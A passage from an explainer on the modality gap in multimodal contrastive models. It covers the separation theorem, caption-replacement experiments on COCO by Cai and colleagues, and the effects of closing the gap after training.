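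The third term creates pressure towards separation, but that doesn't prove that a gap must form. In the example with the extra coordinate, the loss is no lower with the gap than without it. The separation theorem also holds one group of embeddings fixed, whereas training moves both.

Cai and colleagues then trained models on COCO after replacing some captions with captions of other images that contained an object of the same category. The more captions they replaced, the larger the gap became and the worse the models did at retrieval. This fits their theory, since alignment counteracts the separation less when captions match their images less exactly. It also fits the explanation based on unequal information, because the replacement captions reveal less about the image. Both explanations could hold, since the loss could cause the separation while imperfect captions determine its size.

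A smaller gap isn't necessarily better. Cai and colleagues found trained OpenCLIP models with similar retrieval scores but very different gaps. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) recounts two attempts to close the gap after training, by shifting all the embeddings from one modality or by removing the few dimensions responsible for the gap. Both sometimes made the models worse at other tasks. If the gap were only a constant extra coordinate, removing it would do no harm, so in real models those dimensions probably also carry useful information.
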